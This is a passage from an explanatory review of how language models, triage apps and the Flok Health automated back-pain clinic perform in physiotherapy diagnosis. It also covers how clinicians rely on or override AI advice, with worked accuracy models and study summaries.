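Any model the physiotherapist uses can work only with what someone has asked, examined and written down. If an older woman has sudden back pain and nobody taps on her spine, or nobody records that the tapping hurt, the model lacks an important sign of a fracture. A chatbot can suggest further questions and tests, but choosing them well is a large part of diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence in Physical Therapy Education*, Hao, Yao and Siu (2025) tested this skill by giving ChatGPT-4 ten cases in stages. Two physiotherapists scored its accuracy from 1 to 5, and it averaged 4.4 for interpreting examination findings and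 3.7 for planning the examination. It tended to list standard tests without accounting for how easily they might aggravate the patient's pain, and it did not consistently screen for red flags in the spinal cases.

Symptom checkers, an older kind of app, ask the user a series of questions and return possible diagnoses and advice on urgency. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies*, Gehlen, Joost and colleagues (2025) had four orthopaedic surgeons diagnose 30 written cases and then enter them into the apps. With up to three suggestions per case, the surgeons named the right diagnosis in 84.4% of cases and the apps in 35.8%. The best app, Ada, reached 54.2%.

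The apps' advice on urgency depended heavily on who entered the case. One app, Babylon, rated urgency correctly in 22% of cases when one surgeon entered them and 63% when another did, although both worked from the same 30 descriptions. The apps sometimes asked about things the descriptions didn't cover, so the surgeons probably filled the gaps differently. The figures suggest that the apps were less cautious than the specialists, although Gehlen and colleagues conclude the opposite. Babylon rated urgency too low in 44% of cases and too high in 14%, and underestimating urgency may delay treatment.

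### What a fuller history added in 160 patients with back pain

*Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the notes matter. The study used the records of 160 people who came to a Beijing orthopaedic clinic with low back pain in late 2024, 20 for each of eight diagnoses. Six counted as musculoskeletal: a slipped disc, a narrowed spinal canal, ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine), a vertebral fracture due to osteoporosis, a spinal infection and cancer that had spread to the spine. The other two were urinary disease and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow that can begin with ordinary-looking back pain.

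Each model first received only the patient's main complaint and then, in a new chat, a 33-item questionnaire covering symptoms, medical history, social background and examination findings, such as pain when the doctor tapped the spine. Both times, the model had to classify the problem as musculoskeletal or not. If it was, the model had to give the most likely diagnosis and three alternatives; if not, it had to give the right hospital department. Two orthopaedic surgeons had agreed on the correct answers using fuller records.

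Given only the complaint, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 35.0% of the 120 musculoskeletal cases and DeepSeek 48.3%. With the questionnaire, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 87.5% and DeepSeek 76.7%. For both models, the number of alternative diagnoses matching the surgeons' list rose from about 1.3 to 2.0 out of three.

The table shows the share of patients each model diagnosed correctly. For myeloma, it shows the share each model referred to haematology, the department for blood diseases.

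| Condition (20 patients each) | ChatGPT, complaint only | ChatGPT, questionnaire | DeepSeek, complaint only | DeepSeek, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipped disc | 80% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Narrowed spinal canal | 25% | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Vertebral fracture | 10% | 100% | 60% | 85% |
| Spinal infection | 30% | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Cancer spread to the spine | 15% | 75% | 25% | 55% |
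| Multiple myeloma | 55% | 60% | 45% | 55% |

ChatGPT's result for fractures rose from 2 of 20 patients to all 20 without any change to the model. A doctor had asked the questions and examined the patients. The doctor's suspicions probably also influenced the notes, since someone who suspects a fracture is more likely to tap the spine and record the result. A model that receives notes from a less thorough examination may therefore do worse than these figures suggest.

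Ma and colleagues also report "triage accuracy", which is how often a model correctly separated musculoskeletal problems from others and chose the right department for the others. It rose from 75.6% to 93.1% for ChatGPT and from 84.4% to 90.6% for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's gain was not statistically significant. These figures are a poor guide to safety because cancer that had spread to the spine counted as musculoskeletal. With only the complaint, DeepSeek triaged all 20 of these patients correctly but recognised the cancer in just 5. With the questionnaire, it recognised the cancer in 11 but triaged only 16 correctly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models confused some of these tumours with myeloma. Mistaking them for myeloma would at least lead to tests for cancer, whereas a patient correctly triaged as musculoskeletal but wrongly diagnosed with a slipped disc might go home with exercises.

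A separate, more useful safety analysis covered the 80 patients with a fracture, infection, spinal tumour or myeloma and counted errors that could delay their care. With only the complaint, ChatGPT made 48 such errors and DeepSeek made 38. With the questionnaire, these fell to 16 and 28. If we treat the remaining patients as detected, sensitivity for serious disease rose from 40% to 80% for ChatGPT and from 53% to 65% for DeepSeek. These figures are approximate, partly because the paper reports eight dangerous errors by DeepSeek in spinal infection but only seven wrong diagnoses.

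Myeloma remained difficult even with the questionnaire. Doctors usually need blood tests, imaging and often a bone marrow sample to diagnose it, and these are rarely available at a first visit. The scoring was also strict, because a referral to oncology or general medicine counted as wrong. With only 20 patients, ChatGPT's 60% is compatible with a true rate between 36% and 81%.

The study's largest gap is that none of the eight groups had nonspecific back pain, which accounts for most back pain in ordinary practice. The study therefore can't show how often the models would suspect cancer or infection in patients who have neither. In the American military data, about 5 in 1,000 people with back pain received a cancer diagnosis. If a model suspected cancer in three of those five and in 5% of the others, or about 50 people, only about one in 18 of its suspicions would be correct. Ma and colleagues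 also did not test physiotherapists on the same records, so the study can't show whether either model would detect serious disease more often than a physiotherapist would.

### The same case described for a patient or a specialist

The wording of the request also affects a model's answer, even when the clinical details are identical. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) wrote 80 fictional cases, 24 of which needed urgent care for problems such as infected joints, fractures and loss of blood supply. They entered each case into ChatGPT in January 2026, when the standard interface used a model labelled GPT-5.2 Instant. They did this once with each of three prompts, which told the model that it was responding to a patient, helping a general physician or helping an orthopaedic surgeon. Two surgeons scored the 240 answers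 without being told which prompt had produced them.

The main measure was under-triage, which here meant failing to recommend timely urgent care or giving reassurance that could delay it.

| Prompt written for | Urgent cases under-triaged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| General physician | 6 of 24 | 25.0% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |

The model seldom recommended a harmful treatment. More often, it missed the urgency or reassured the patient too much. It did better with the non-urgent cases, correctly classifying 53 of 56 by Gökmen and colleagues' count. So the model was least safe when it addressed patients, who are also the least able to notice wrong advice.

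The size of the difference is uncertain. The difference between the patient and surgeon prompts was only just statistically significant, and the one between the patient and physician prompts was not significant. The researchers ran each combination of case and prompt only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The professional prompts also included hints about urgency, with a question about which "delays should be avoided" in the physician prompt and one about whether "urgent escalation" was needed in the surgeon prompt, while the patient prompt included a request for patient-friendly language. These hints may have helped as much as the mention of a professional. A developer could test this by adding them to the patient prompt.

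Gökmen and colleagues also compared 20 pairs of cases that differed in one detail, such as a fever, a history of cancer or weakness in the arm. In six pairs, the advice did not change as it should have, usually because the model did not raise the urgency when the researchers added a warning sign. A physiotherapist can't assume that a model has given a fever proper weight just because the notes mention it.

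Another limitation is that the prompts included an instruction not to ask questions. In an ordinary chat, the model might have asked about fever or numbness and then given safer advice. But the patient would have to understand the questions and answer them accurately, which is the same problem the surgeons had with the symptom checkers.

### How physiotherapists rated reasoning models

A correct diagnosis is only one part of a physiotherapist's reasoning, so Knauer and colleagues tested three reasoning models from mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) on the wider process. For each of five published cases of low back pain, the models had to form a first hypothesis, choose tests, revise the hypothesis based on the results and plan treatment. Five Austrian physiotherapists, all university lecturers who also treated patients, rated the answers from 0 to 10 for reasoning, completeness,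 correctness, relevance and usefulness.

The median ratings were all 8 or 9, and no model received a rating below 4. However, the physiotherapists disagreed about which answers were better. The reliability of their average ratings was 0.12 overall and 0.00 for reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This may be partly because most ratings were high, which left few differences to agree on. Knauer and colleagues also suspect that physiotherapists differ in how they manage back pain. In either case, a clinic can't use the ratings to choose among the three models.

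The physiotherapists' written comments are more informative. They praised the models' clear structure and broad range of hypotheses, but found that the models listed many tests without prioritising them and stuck too closely to their first hypothesis. They also found that Gemini gave red flags too little priority, and that some of DeepSeek's treatment suggestions would have been unsafe before a doctor had cleared the patient. When they contrasted the models with expert reasoning, they most often cited what the researchers call intuition, the pattern recognition that comes from experience. For example, a physiotherapist who sees a patient wince during a test may skip later ones, but a model working from a written case doesn't get that cue.

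One of the five patients had cancer pressing on the cauda equina, the bundle of nerves at the base of the spine. The patient had numbness in the saddle area, incontinence and unexplained weight loss. The physiotherapists approved of Gemini's advice to stop physiotherapy and refer the patient urgently. This is reassuring, but a case with so many classic signs is fairly easy to recognise, and the published report may have been in the models' training data.

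The models gave very similar answers when the researchers repeated a prompt, with median similarity scores of about 0.9 out of 1. Those scores compare the meaning of whole texts, so two long answers could score highly even if only one recommended an urgent referral. Knauer and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and estimate that a study would need about 23 raters to detect a one-point difference between models. No physiotherapists answered the same cases for comparison, so a rating of 9 does not show that a model reasons as well as a physiotherapist.

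### Older tests and newer models

Studies of ChatGPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT-3.5 and its successor ChatGPT-4o each matched clinical guidelines on only three of nine questions about sciatica, while the best chatbot, Perplexity, matched six. A low score did not always mean bad advice, since all six chatbots lost a point for recommending exercise more strongly than the guidelines did.

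Later models do well in written exams. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tests of large language models' medical competence*, gave ten models 200 questions from a Chinese examination for rehabilitation therapists. All ten passed, with scores from 78.5% to 93.5%. Their error rates were higher on questions about clinical decisions and cases than on questions about theory. The gap was larger for the four English-language models (18.8% compared with 13.0%) than for the six Chinese ones (10.6% compared with 9.2%). The case questions came with a list of possible answers, so they did not test whether the models could assess a patient without one.

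Models also have an easier task when the diagnosis is already known. In *Large Language Models in Shoulder Dislocation* (Ayas, Sözlü and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each answered 65 questions about a first-time shoulder dislocation after the joint was back in place. Experts found clinically important errors or omissions in 10 of the 195 answers, or about 5%. The prompt ruled out a fracture and damage to nerves or blood vessels unless the question mentioned them, so the models rarely had to detect these problems themselves.

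Developers have since released newer models than those tested in these studies, and the newer ones may well recognise serious disease more often. As with imaging software, a clinic needs test results for the exact model it will use. With a language model, it also needs results for its own prompt and the kind of notes it keeps. Even with better models, clinicians will still need to examine patients well, because a fracture and a muscle strain may look identical in a one-line complaint.

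### Flok Health's automated clinic

Flok Health, a British company, runs a physiotherapy clinic for back pain where software assesses and treats most patients without a physiotherapist. According to NHS Lothian, the health board for the Edinburgh area, patients can refer themselves or be referred by a GP or other local service. They use a phone app that offers same-day appointments.

The BBC's *There's an AI physio seeing patients in the UK* (2025) describes an app that offers appointments resembling video calls, using recordings of a physiotherapist. The app asks about symptoms and responds to the patient's answers. The article compares it to a "choose-your-own-adventure book" with more than a billion possible combinations of treatment. This suggests that the app selects prepared material rather than composing new sentences as ChatGPT does. That should prevent it from inventing advice, but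 it also limits the app to problems its designers anticipated.

At the first appointment, the app assesses the patient and either accepts them for treatment, redirects them to another service such as a GP or the NHS 111 phone line, or passes them to Flok's clinical staff for a remote appointment. An accepted patient usually starts with six weekly video sessions, in which the app prescribes exercises, monitors symptoms and adjusts the treatment. These sessions also give the app further chances to detect that a patient is getting worse.

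NHS Lothian reports that in a 2023 pilot with NHS staff who had back pain, the app accepted 92% of patients and redirected 5%. Flok's clinicians assessed the other 3%. They accepted all but one of these patients and sent that one for urgent care. More than 1,000 staff took part in similar pilots at four organisations, and Flok was not aware of any missed red flags.

That claim is weaker than it sounds, because Flok checked the safety of its triage by following up the patients it had redirected. This could show whether the redirections were necessary, but a missed case would most likely be among the 92% of patients the app had accepted. Their weekly sessions might have revealed some missed cases, but not those of patients who stopped using the app and went to a hospital instead. People well enough to work for the NHS are also likely to be healthier than many other back-pain patients.

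Flok has official approval both for its software and as a care provider, but a patient can't infer from either approval how often the app misses a serious disease. NHS Education for Scotland's *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (2026) describes the software as a CE-marked Class IIa medical device. Device classes run from I for the lowest risk to III for the highest, and an outside body has to assess a Class IIa device before the maker can sell it. Flok is also registered with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England. Digital Health's *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list* explains that this registration allows Flok to provide treatment for disease, disorder or injury.

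### The Cambridgeshire pilot

The largest published test of Flok in England took place in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in 2025. Digital Health reports that more than 2,500 patients used the clinic over 12 weeks and that the waiting list for back pain fell by 55%. It also describes the 55% as a fall in waiting times, but a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean shorter waits. The average wait for all musculoskeletal conditions reportedly fell by 44%, from 18 weeks to under 10.

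The Guardian's *First NHS AI-run physio clinic in England halves back-pain waiting list* (2025) cites the NHS trust that ran the pilot as its source for the result. It also reports experts' warning that care through technology could increase health inequalities, because people without a suitable phone, or without enough English to follow the videos, might benefit less.

Flok plausibly shortened the queue, since 2,500 patients is a large number for a local service. But the pilot had no comparison group, and during the same period the trust also ran "superclinics" and community assessment days, which would have shortened the queue even without the app. Referrals may also have fallen, or staff may have removed people who no longer needed an appointment. A comparison with similar areas that had the extra clinics but not Flok would have helped separate these effects. The trust could also have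 introduced the app one district at a time, in random order.

The earlier pilot at Cambridge University Hospitals provides some further evidence. NHS Lothian reports that the trust's waiting list for face-to-face musculoskeletal appointments grew by more than 50% after the pilot ended. A waiting list that grows again once a service stops is more convincing evidence than a single fall, but one hospital's list can change for many reasons.

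The pilot's figures also can't show whether patients got the right diagnosis, because a patient whom the app accepts leaves the queue whether the back pain comes from a stiff joint or a tumour. DigitalHealth.London's *Flok Health* reports that more than 75% of patients said the treatment had improved or resolved their symptoms, but back pain often improves without treatment, so this doesn't confirm the diagnosis either. To estimate the treatment's benefit, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar people who waited for a physiotherapist.

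### A patient with cauda equina syndrome

One Cambridgeshire patient's story has become an example of what the clinic can do. She had cauda equina syndrome, which can cause paralysis and incontinence if surgeons don't relieve the pressure on the nerves quickly. The most detailed account, from the Romanian website Lyla, relies largely on the patient's recollections and includes a comment from the NHS trust but no medical records, so its details may not be fully reliable.

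The 47-year-old care worker developed severe back pain on 20 April 2025. Two days later, she saw her GP, who put the pain down to her existing fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain) and referred her to Flok. She used the app on 25 April. It flagged her symptoms and limited movement as serious and advised her to go to an emergency department. She went, but the staff sent her home with muscle relaxants.

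On Monday 28 April, Kirsty Henderson, a senior physiotherapist at Flok, reviewed the assessment and phoned the patient. Henderson recognised that the patient might have cauda equina syndrome, told her she needed an MRI scan and explained how to make her case to the doctors. The GP again did not help, so a friend took her back to the emergency department. This time the doctors admitted her, and a scan showed discs pressing on the nerves. She had a five-hour operation on 1 May. Her pain has gone, but she has not regained full use of her left leg.

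The app and the physiotherapist played different roles in this story, though they are easy to confuse, especially because the recorded physiotherapist in the BBC article is also called Kirsty. The app correctly advised the patient to seek emergency care, but its warning was not enough to get her a scan. By this account, the physiotherapist was the first person to identify the likely disease and the scan that could confirm it. Her explanation also helped the patient persist after two services had turned her away.

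The three-day gap between the app's warning and the physiotherapist's call was also a weakness, although the emergency department had seen the patient in the meantime. CSP, the professional body for British physiotherapists, describes a national pathway that requires an emergency referral when someone with back or leg pain has certain new symptoms, such as difficulty starting to urinate that began within the past two weeks. An automated clinic that flags such a patient on a Friday evening needs someone to check that evening whether the hospital has acted on the warning.

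Ordinary care also fails patients with this disease. An investigation by HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, describes a woman who reached a specialist centre just over 12 hours after her MRI scan. Her operation did not start until that afternoon, partly because another patient took priority and X-ray facilities were unavailable in the operating theatre. Evaluations of Flok should therefore compare its safety with that of the care patients would otherwise get, including the delays and missed diagnoses in that care.

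### Why three out of three is weak evidence

A single success can't show how often an automated clinic detects cauda equina syndrome, because if the app wrongly accepted a patient with the condition, the missed diagnosis might never be traced back to it. Even complete records from a pilot as large as Cambridgeshire's would leave great uncertainty. If 1 in 1,000 patients had a certain serious disease, for example, we would expect two or three cases among 2,500 patients. If there were three and the app caught them all, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, but three cases are too few for a precise estimate.

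An app with a much lower true sensitivity could achieve the same result by luck. If each case has the same chance of detection, then:

probability of catching all three = sensitivity × sensitivity × sensitivity

An app that misses half of all cases would catch all three one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the sensitivity at which the probability of catching all three falls to 2.5%. That sensitivity is 29% (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 is about 0.025), so three out of three is compatible with an app that misses seven cases in ten.

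The table shows how many patients a study would need on average if the app never missed a case. The last column uses the rate of cauda equina syndrome in the American military data, about 1 in 6,500 people with back pain.

| Cases, all caught | Lowest sensitivity compatible with the result | Patients needed at 1 in 1,000 | Patients needed at 1 in 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 3,000 | 19,500 |
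| 10 | 69% | 10,000 | 65,000 |
| 36 | 90% | 36,000 | 234,000 |
| 72 | 95% | 72,000 | 468,000 |

At the military rate, a pilot with 2,500 patients would have about a two-in-three chance of including no case of cauda equina syndrome. If it included none, even an unsafe app would miss no cases. Overall accuracy is no more helpful, because for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, an app that accepted everyone would be right 99.9% of the time.

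Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing sensitivity and false alarms separately. To test sensitivity, they could take the records of 100 people with confirmed cauda equina syndrome and give the app only what each person knew before diagnosis. Ma and colleagues similarly included as many patients with spinal tumours as with slipped discs. The app might do better in such a test than in practice, because records written after diagnosis are likely to include bladder symptoms that a worried patient might leave out. Researchers could measure false alarms among ordinary users, since plenty of them do not have the disease.

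To find missed cases in real use, the NHS would have to follow up the patients the app accepted. It could check hospital records for emergency spinal surgery or a new cancer diagnosis within, say, three months. This would also find patients who had stopped using the app and gone to a different hospital. Researchers could combine the records of every region that uses Flok to reach the numbers in the table much sooner than any one pilot could.

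## What happens when clinicians decide with AI advice

The footballer's physiotherapist suspects a torn ligament before any software runs. If an MRI program then labels the ligament intact, she has to decide whether to keep her view, change it or examine the knee again.

The clinician may also see the program's result before the footballer arrives. She might then ask fewer questions about the injury, or feel less movement in the knee because she expects none, so her examination would no longer be an independent check on the program.

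### Following and rejecting advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A clinician can't be sure at the time which advice is correct, so researchers measure reliance over many cases with known answers.

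Researchers learn most about how AI advice affects decisions when clinicians record their own view before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when the clinician's initial view and the advice differ and one of them is right.

| First view | AI advice | Clinician keeps the first view | Clinician switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
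| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

When a clinician's initial judgment matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the AI. A physiotherapist who accepts 95% of a program's suggestions may have already reached the same conclusions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists two common measures: how often people's decisions match the AI's and how often people change their decisions after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree with the AI or to switch.

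Agreement between a clinician and an AI tool can do harm if it makes the clinician surer of a mistake. The editorial *Artificial intelligence and radiographer preliminary image evaluation* cites a British study in which reporting radiographers would be more certain of a diagnosis if an AI tool agreed and would seek a second opinion if it didn't. If both miss the same fracture, nothing prompts a second opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed their confidence in a mammogram reading but not the reading itself. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

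### When a clinician's review improves on the AI

A simple model shows what a clinician's review adds to a yes-or-no diagnosis. Let a be the AI's accuracy, w the share of its correct answers that the clinician overrides, and c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects. Then:

team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician changes 9 of its 90 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 4 of its 10 errors. Together they get 85 cases right, five fewer than the program alone.

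Her review helps only if she repairs more answers than she spoils, which means that (1 − a)c must be larger than aw. Rearranging gives:

c / w > a / (1 − a)

If the program is right 90% of the time, the clinician's overrides improve accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In the example, she is only four times as likely. If she still corrected 40% of the errors, she would have to override no more than about 4% of the correct answers. If the program is right 70% of the time, she only has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

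The calculation is the same as for the Lachman test, with an override as the positive test for an error by the program and c / w as its likelihood ratio. The odds of an error are 1 to 9 before she disagrees and 4 to 9 afterwards, so only 31% of her overrides are correct. For the same c / w, that share would be even smaller with a more accurate program.

The model treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't. If the 4 errors that clinicians corrected were missed spinal infections and the 9 they introduced led to unnecessary blood tests, the review would be well worth doing. The values of w and c can also change. Someone who has seen a program succeed a hundred times may check the next result less carefully, so c may fall as a rises. A clinician using the program may also do better than the program but worse than they would have done alone.

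Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The radiologists who read X-rays of children with brittle bones are an example of the first case, since they were more accurate than the software and improved further when they used it.

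### Optometrists and radiographers

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) gave 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital the same 30 cases. For ten cases, the optometrists had a retinal scan, a photograph and basic details about the patient. For another ten, they also saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis. For the remaining ten, they also saw both the probabilities and a coloured overlay marking the abnormal areas the AI had found. The three sets were matched for diagnosis and difficulty.

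The optometrists chose the right diagnosis from ten options in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the AI's probabilities, and 68% with both the probabilities and the overlay. When they and the AI were both wrong, they usually gave the same wrong diagnosis (58 times out of 65 with the probabilities alone). This looks like automation bias, though a misleading scan could also have led both to the same mistake.

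The overlay also led some optometrists to the wrong diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was correct. In one case, the AI correctly classified the retina as normal, but the overlay coloured in small patches as a membrane on its surface, and 7 of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In another, the AI correctly suggested dry macular degeneration, but the overlay marked possible fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which needs different treatment. In matched cases without an overlay, almost all of them were right. Yet the optometrists reported trusting the AI more when they had the overlay.

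Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students. Each participant looked at three X-ray examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21 of the arm and hand, and decided whether anything was abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and a confidence percentage. The AI diagnosed only 12 of the 21 examinations correctly.

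Correct AI feedback raised the qualified radiographers' accuracy from 50.5% to 65.2%, while incorrect feedback lowered their accuracy from 68.6% to 64.3%. The students gained nearly as much from correct advice but lost more from wrong advice, which lowered their accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4%. The heatmap alone didn't help, and it made the participants less accurate on examinations that showed an abnormality.

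The table applies the model to both experiments, using values of w and c calculated from their results.

| Group | Correct AI answers overridden (w) | AI errors corrected (c) | c / w | Ratio needed to beat the AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optometrists, probabilities | 5% | 28% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 81% | 70% | 75% |
| Optometrists, probabilities and overlay | 17% | 33% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 81% | 70% | 68% |
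| Qualified radiographers | 35% | 64% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 57% | 57% | 65% |
| Student radiographers | 43% | 49% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 50% | 57% | 54% |

Only the qualified radiographers did better with the AI than both they and the AI did alone. Before they saw any feedback, they had been more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. The optometrists who were shown probabilities did better than the AI alone, but they would have done better still without it.

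Neither experiment shows how these clinicians would do with a good tool in a clinic. Carmichael and colleagues deliberately picked cases where the AI was wrong or undecided. They describe 20% of its outputs as incorrect, but count 30% as incorrect in their results. The drop from 81% to 75% was no longer significant when they excluded three cases of one condition. Rainey and colleagues collected their data in 2021 with an AI that did poorly on ordinary hospital images. Over 40% of their participants looked at the X-rays on a phone, which helps explain why the qualified radiographers were right only slightly more than half the time.

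If override habits stayed the same, an optometrist with a ratio of 5.3 would improve on any program that is right less than about 84% of the time and do worse than a more accurate one. People might override a better program less often, but that would need testing.

### Therapists assessing stroke exercises

Min Hun Lee and his colleagues have studied how explanations affect therapists' decisions. In *A human-AI collaborative approach for clinical decision making on rehabilitation assessment*, therapists assessed stroke survivors' movements with a system that picked out the most important measurements for each patient. These therapists agreed with one another more than therapists who used a system without this analysis (0.71 compared with 0.66 on the F1 score, where 1 is perfect). Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better decisions, because therapists who follow the same wrong advice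 also agree with one another.

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew recruited five occupational therapists and two physiotherapists, with nearly 13 years' experience on average. The therapists watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and judged how far the arm moved and whether the person leaned or hitched the shoulder to reach the mouth. They then saw the AI's score and could revise their own.

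The therapists used two kinds of explanation. The first showed the three measurements that had most influenced the score and compared the patient's affected arm with the other arm. The second added a counterfactual, which described a change, such as a smaller bend at the elbow, that would lead the AI to give a different score. Lee and Chew hoped this would make the therapists think harder about whether the score was right.

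Each therapist assessed eight videos with each kind of explanation, and the AI was wrong on five of the eight. Wrong advice lowered the therapists' F1 score by 8.6 points out of 100 with the first kind of explanation and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals. With the first kind, it also made the therapists agree with one another slightly more. Ten people with no training in stroke rehabilitation lost 18 points with the first kind and 14 with counterfactuals.

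The counterfactuals led the therapists to follow wrong advice 11 fewer times over 56 decisions, but also to reject correct advice 6 more times. Each decision took 70 seconds instead of 49.

That is a net gain of five correct decisions, but only because the AI was wrong so often. Across the 35 decisions with wrong advice, c rose by about 31 percentage points, and across the 21 with right advice, w rose by 29. If the AI had been right in 90 of 100 cases, the same changes would have corrected 3 more errors and turned about 26 more correct answers into wrong ones. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 52% of the time. Six decisions are far too few for a firm estimate, but an explanation that makes people more sceptical will appear to help in any experiment where most of the advice is wrong.

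Counterfactuals don't always make people more sceptical. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people shown counterfactuals with a range of values instead of a single value relied on the AI more than people who had no explanation. The effect disappeared when key information about the case was hidden.

The program that scored stroke survivors on the Action Research Arm Test also explains its scores by phase of movement. For *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation*, four clinicians who had not helped develop the program each reviewed 100 of its assessments. They agreed with almost all the scores of 0, 1 and 2, but on average with only 67% of the 3s, which mean normal movement. The clinicians evidently didn't accept every score, but they had no unaided scores of their own for comparison, so their near-total agreement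 on the lower scores could reflect either an accurate program or automation bias.

The review also saved little time, taking 2.5 minutes per task compared with 2.7 minutes for the therapists who had scored the recordings by hand for the study.

### Experience and wrong advice

The largest effect of wrong advice was found in a study of doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%.

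These figures show that even experts can give up a correct reading, especially after a run of good advice. But they don't predict how many mistakes a hospital would see, because few real products would be wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed middle ear disease with advice that was right 86% of the time, and their accuracy improved overall. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow wrong advice and also the most likely to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Telling them to trust the software more or less would have corrected one of these mistakes and worsened the other, so they needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

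With a strong language model, rejecting good advice may be the larger problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, asked 42 orthopaedic doctors to diagnose 40 written cases, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. The model alone was right in 90% of cases. With its suggestions, mid-career doctors improved from 42.2% to 68.8% and senior doctors from 58.7% to 83.3%.

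Both groups improved a great deal but still scored below the model. By the formula, the mid-career doctors must have given a different final answer in at least 24% of the cases that the model got right, and the senior doctors in at least 7%. Some of this caution was reasonable. The researchers had warned the doctors that the suggestions might be wrong, and in an ordinary clinic a doctor who doubts a rare disease is usually right, although every case in this study was a rare disease. The doctors also saw the same cases twice in one day, so some may have improved just by thinking again.

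### Judging first

A clinician who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output can compare the two. The NICE committee suggested this order for fracture software, and Lee and Chew cite earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance on the AI.

The radiographers and therapists in the experiments above all made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, and wrong advice still made them less accurate. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024), 16 therapists assessed the same drinking movement. When the AI was wrong, their F1 score fell from 79 before they saw its output to 68 afterwards.

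Clinicians who judge first also have to do the whole assessment themselves, so the software saves them no time on it. A clinic might reserve this approach for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether someone with back pain needs an emergency scan.

### Showing uncertainty

A program that marks its doubtful cases can show clinicians where a review is most likely to help. Suppose the program that is right in 90 of 100 cases marks 20 of them as uncertain, and 8 of its 10 errors are among those 20. The clinician accepts the other 80 answers, of which 78 are right. When she reviews the 20, she still overrides a tenth of the correct answers and corrects four-tenths of the errors, which leaves about 14 of them right. Because she now reviews only the cases where errors are common, the team gets 92 cases right, compared with 85 when she reviewed everything and 90 for the program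 alone.

Having clinicians review only the cases where the AI reports low confidence works only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, the AI missed an abnormality on one examination with a stated confidence of 99.3%, so a clinician working this way would not have reviewed that examination.

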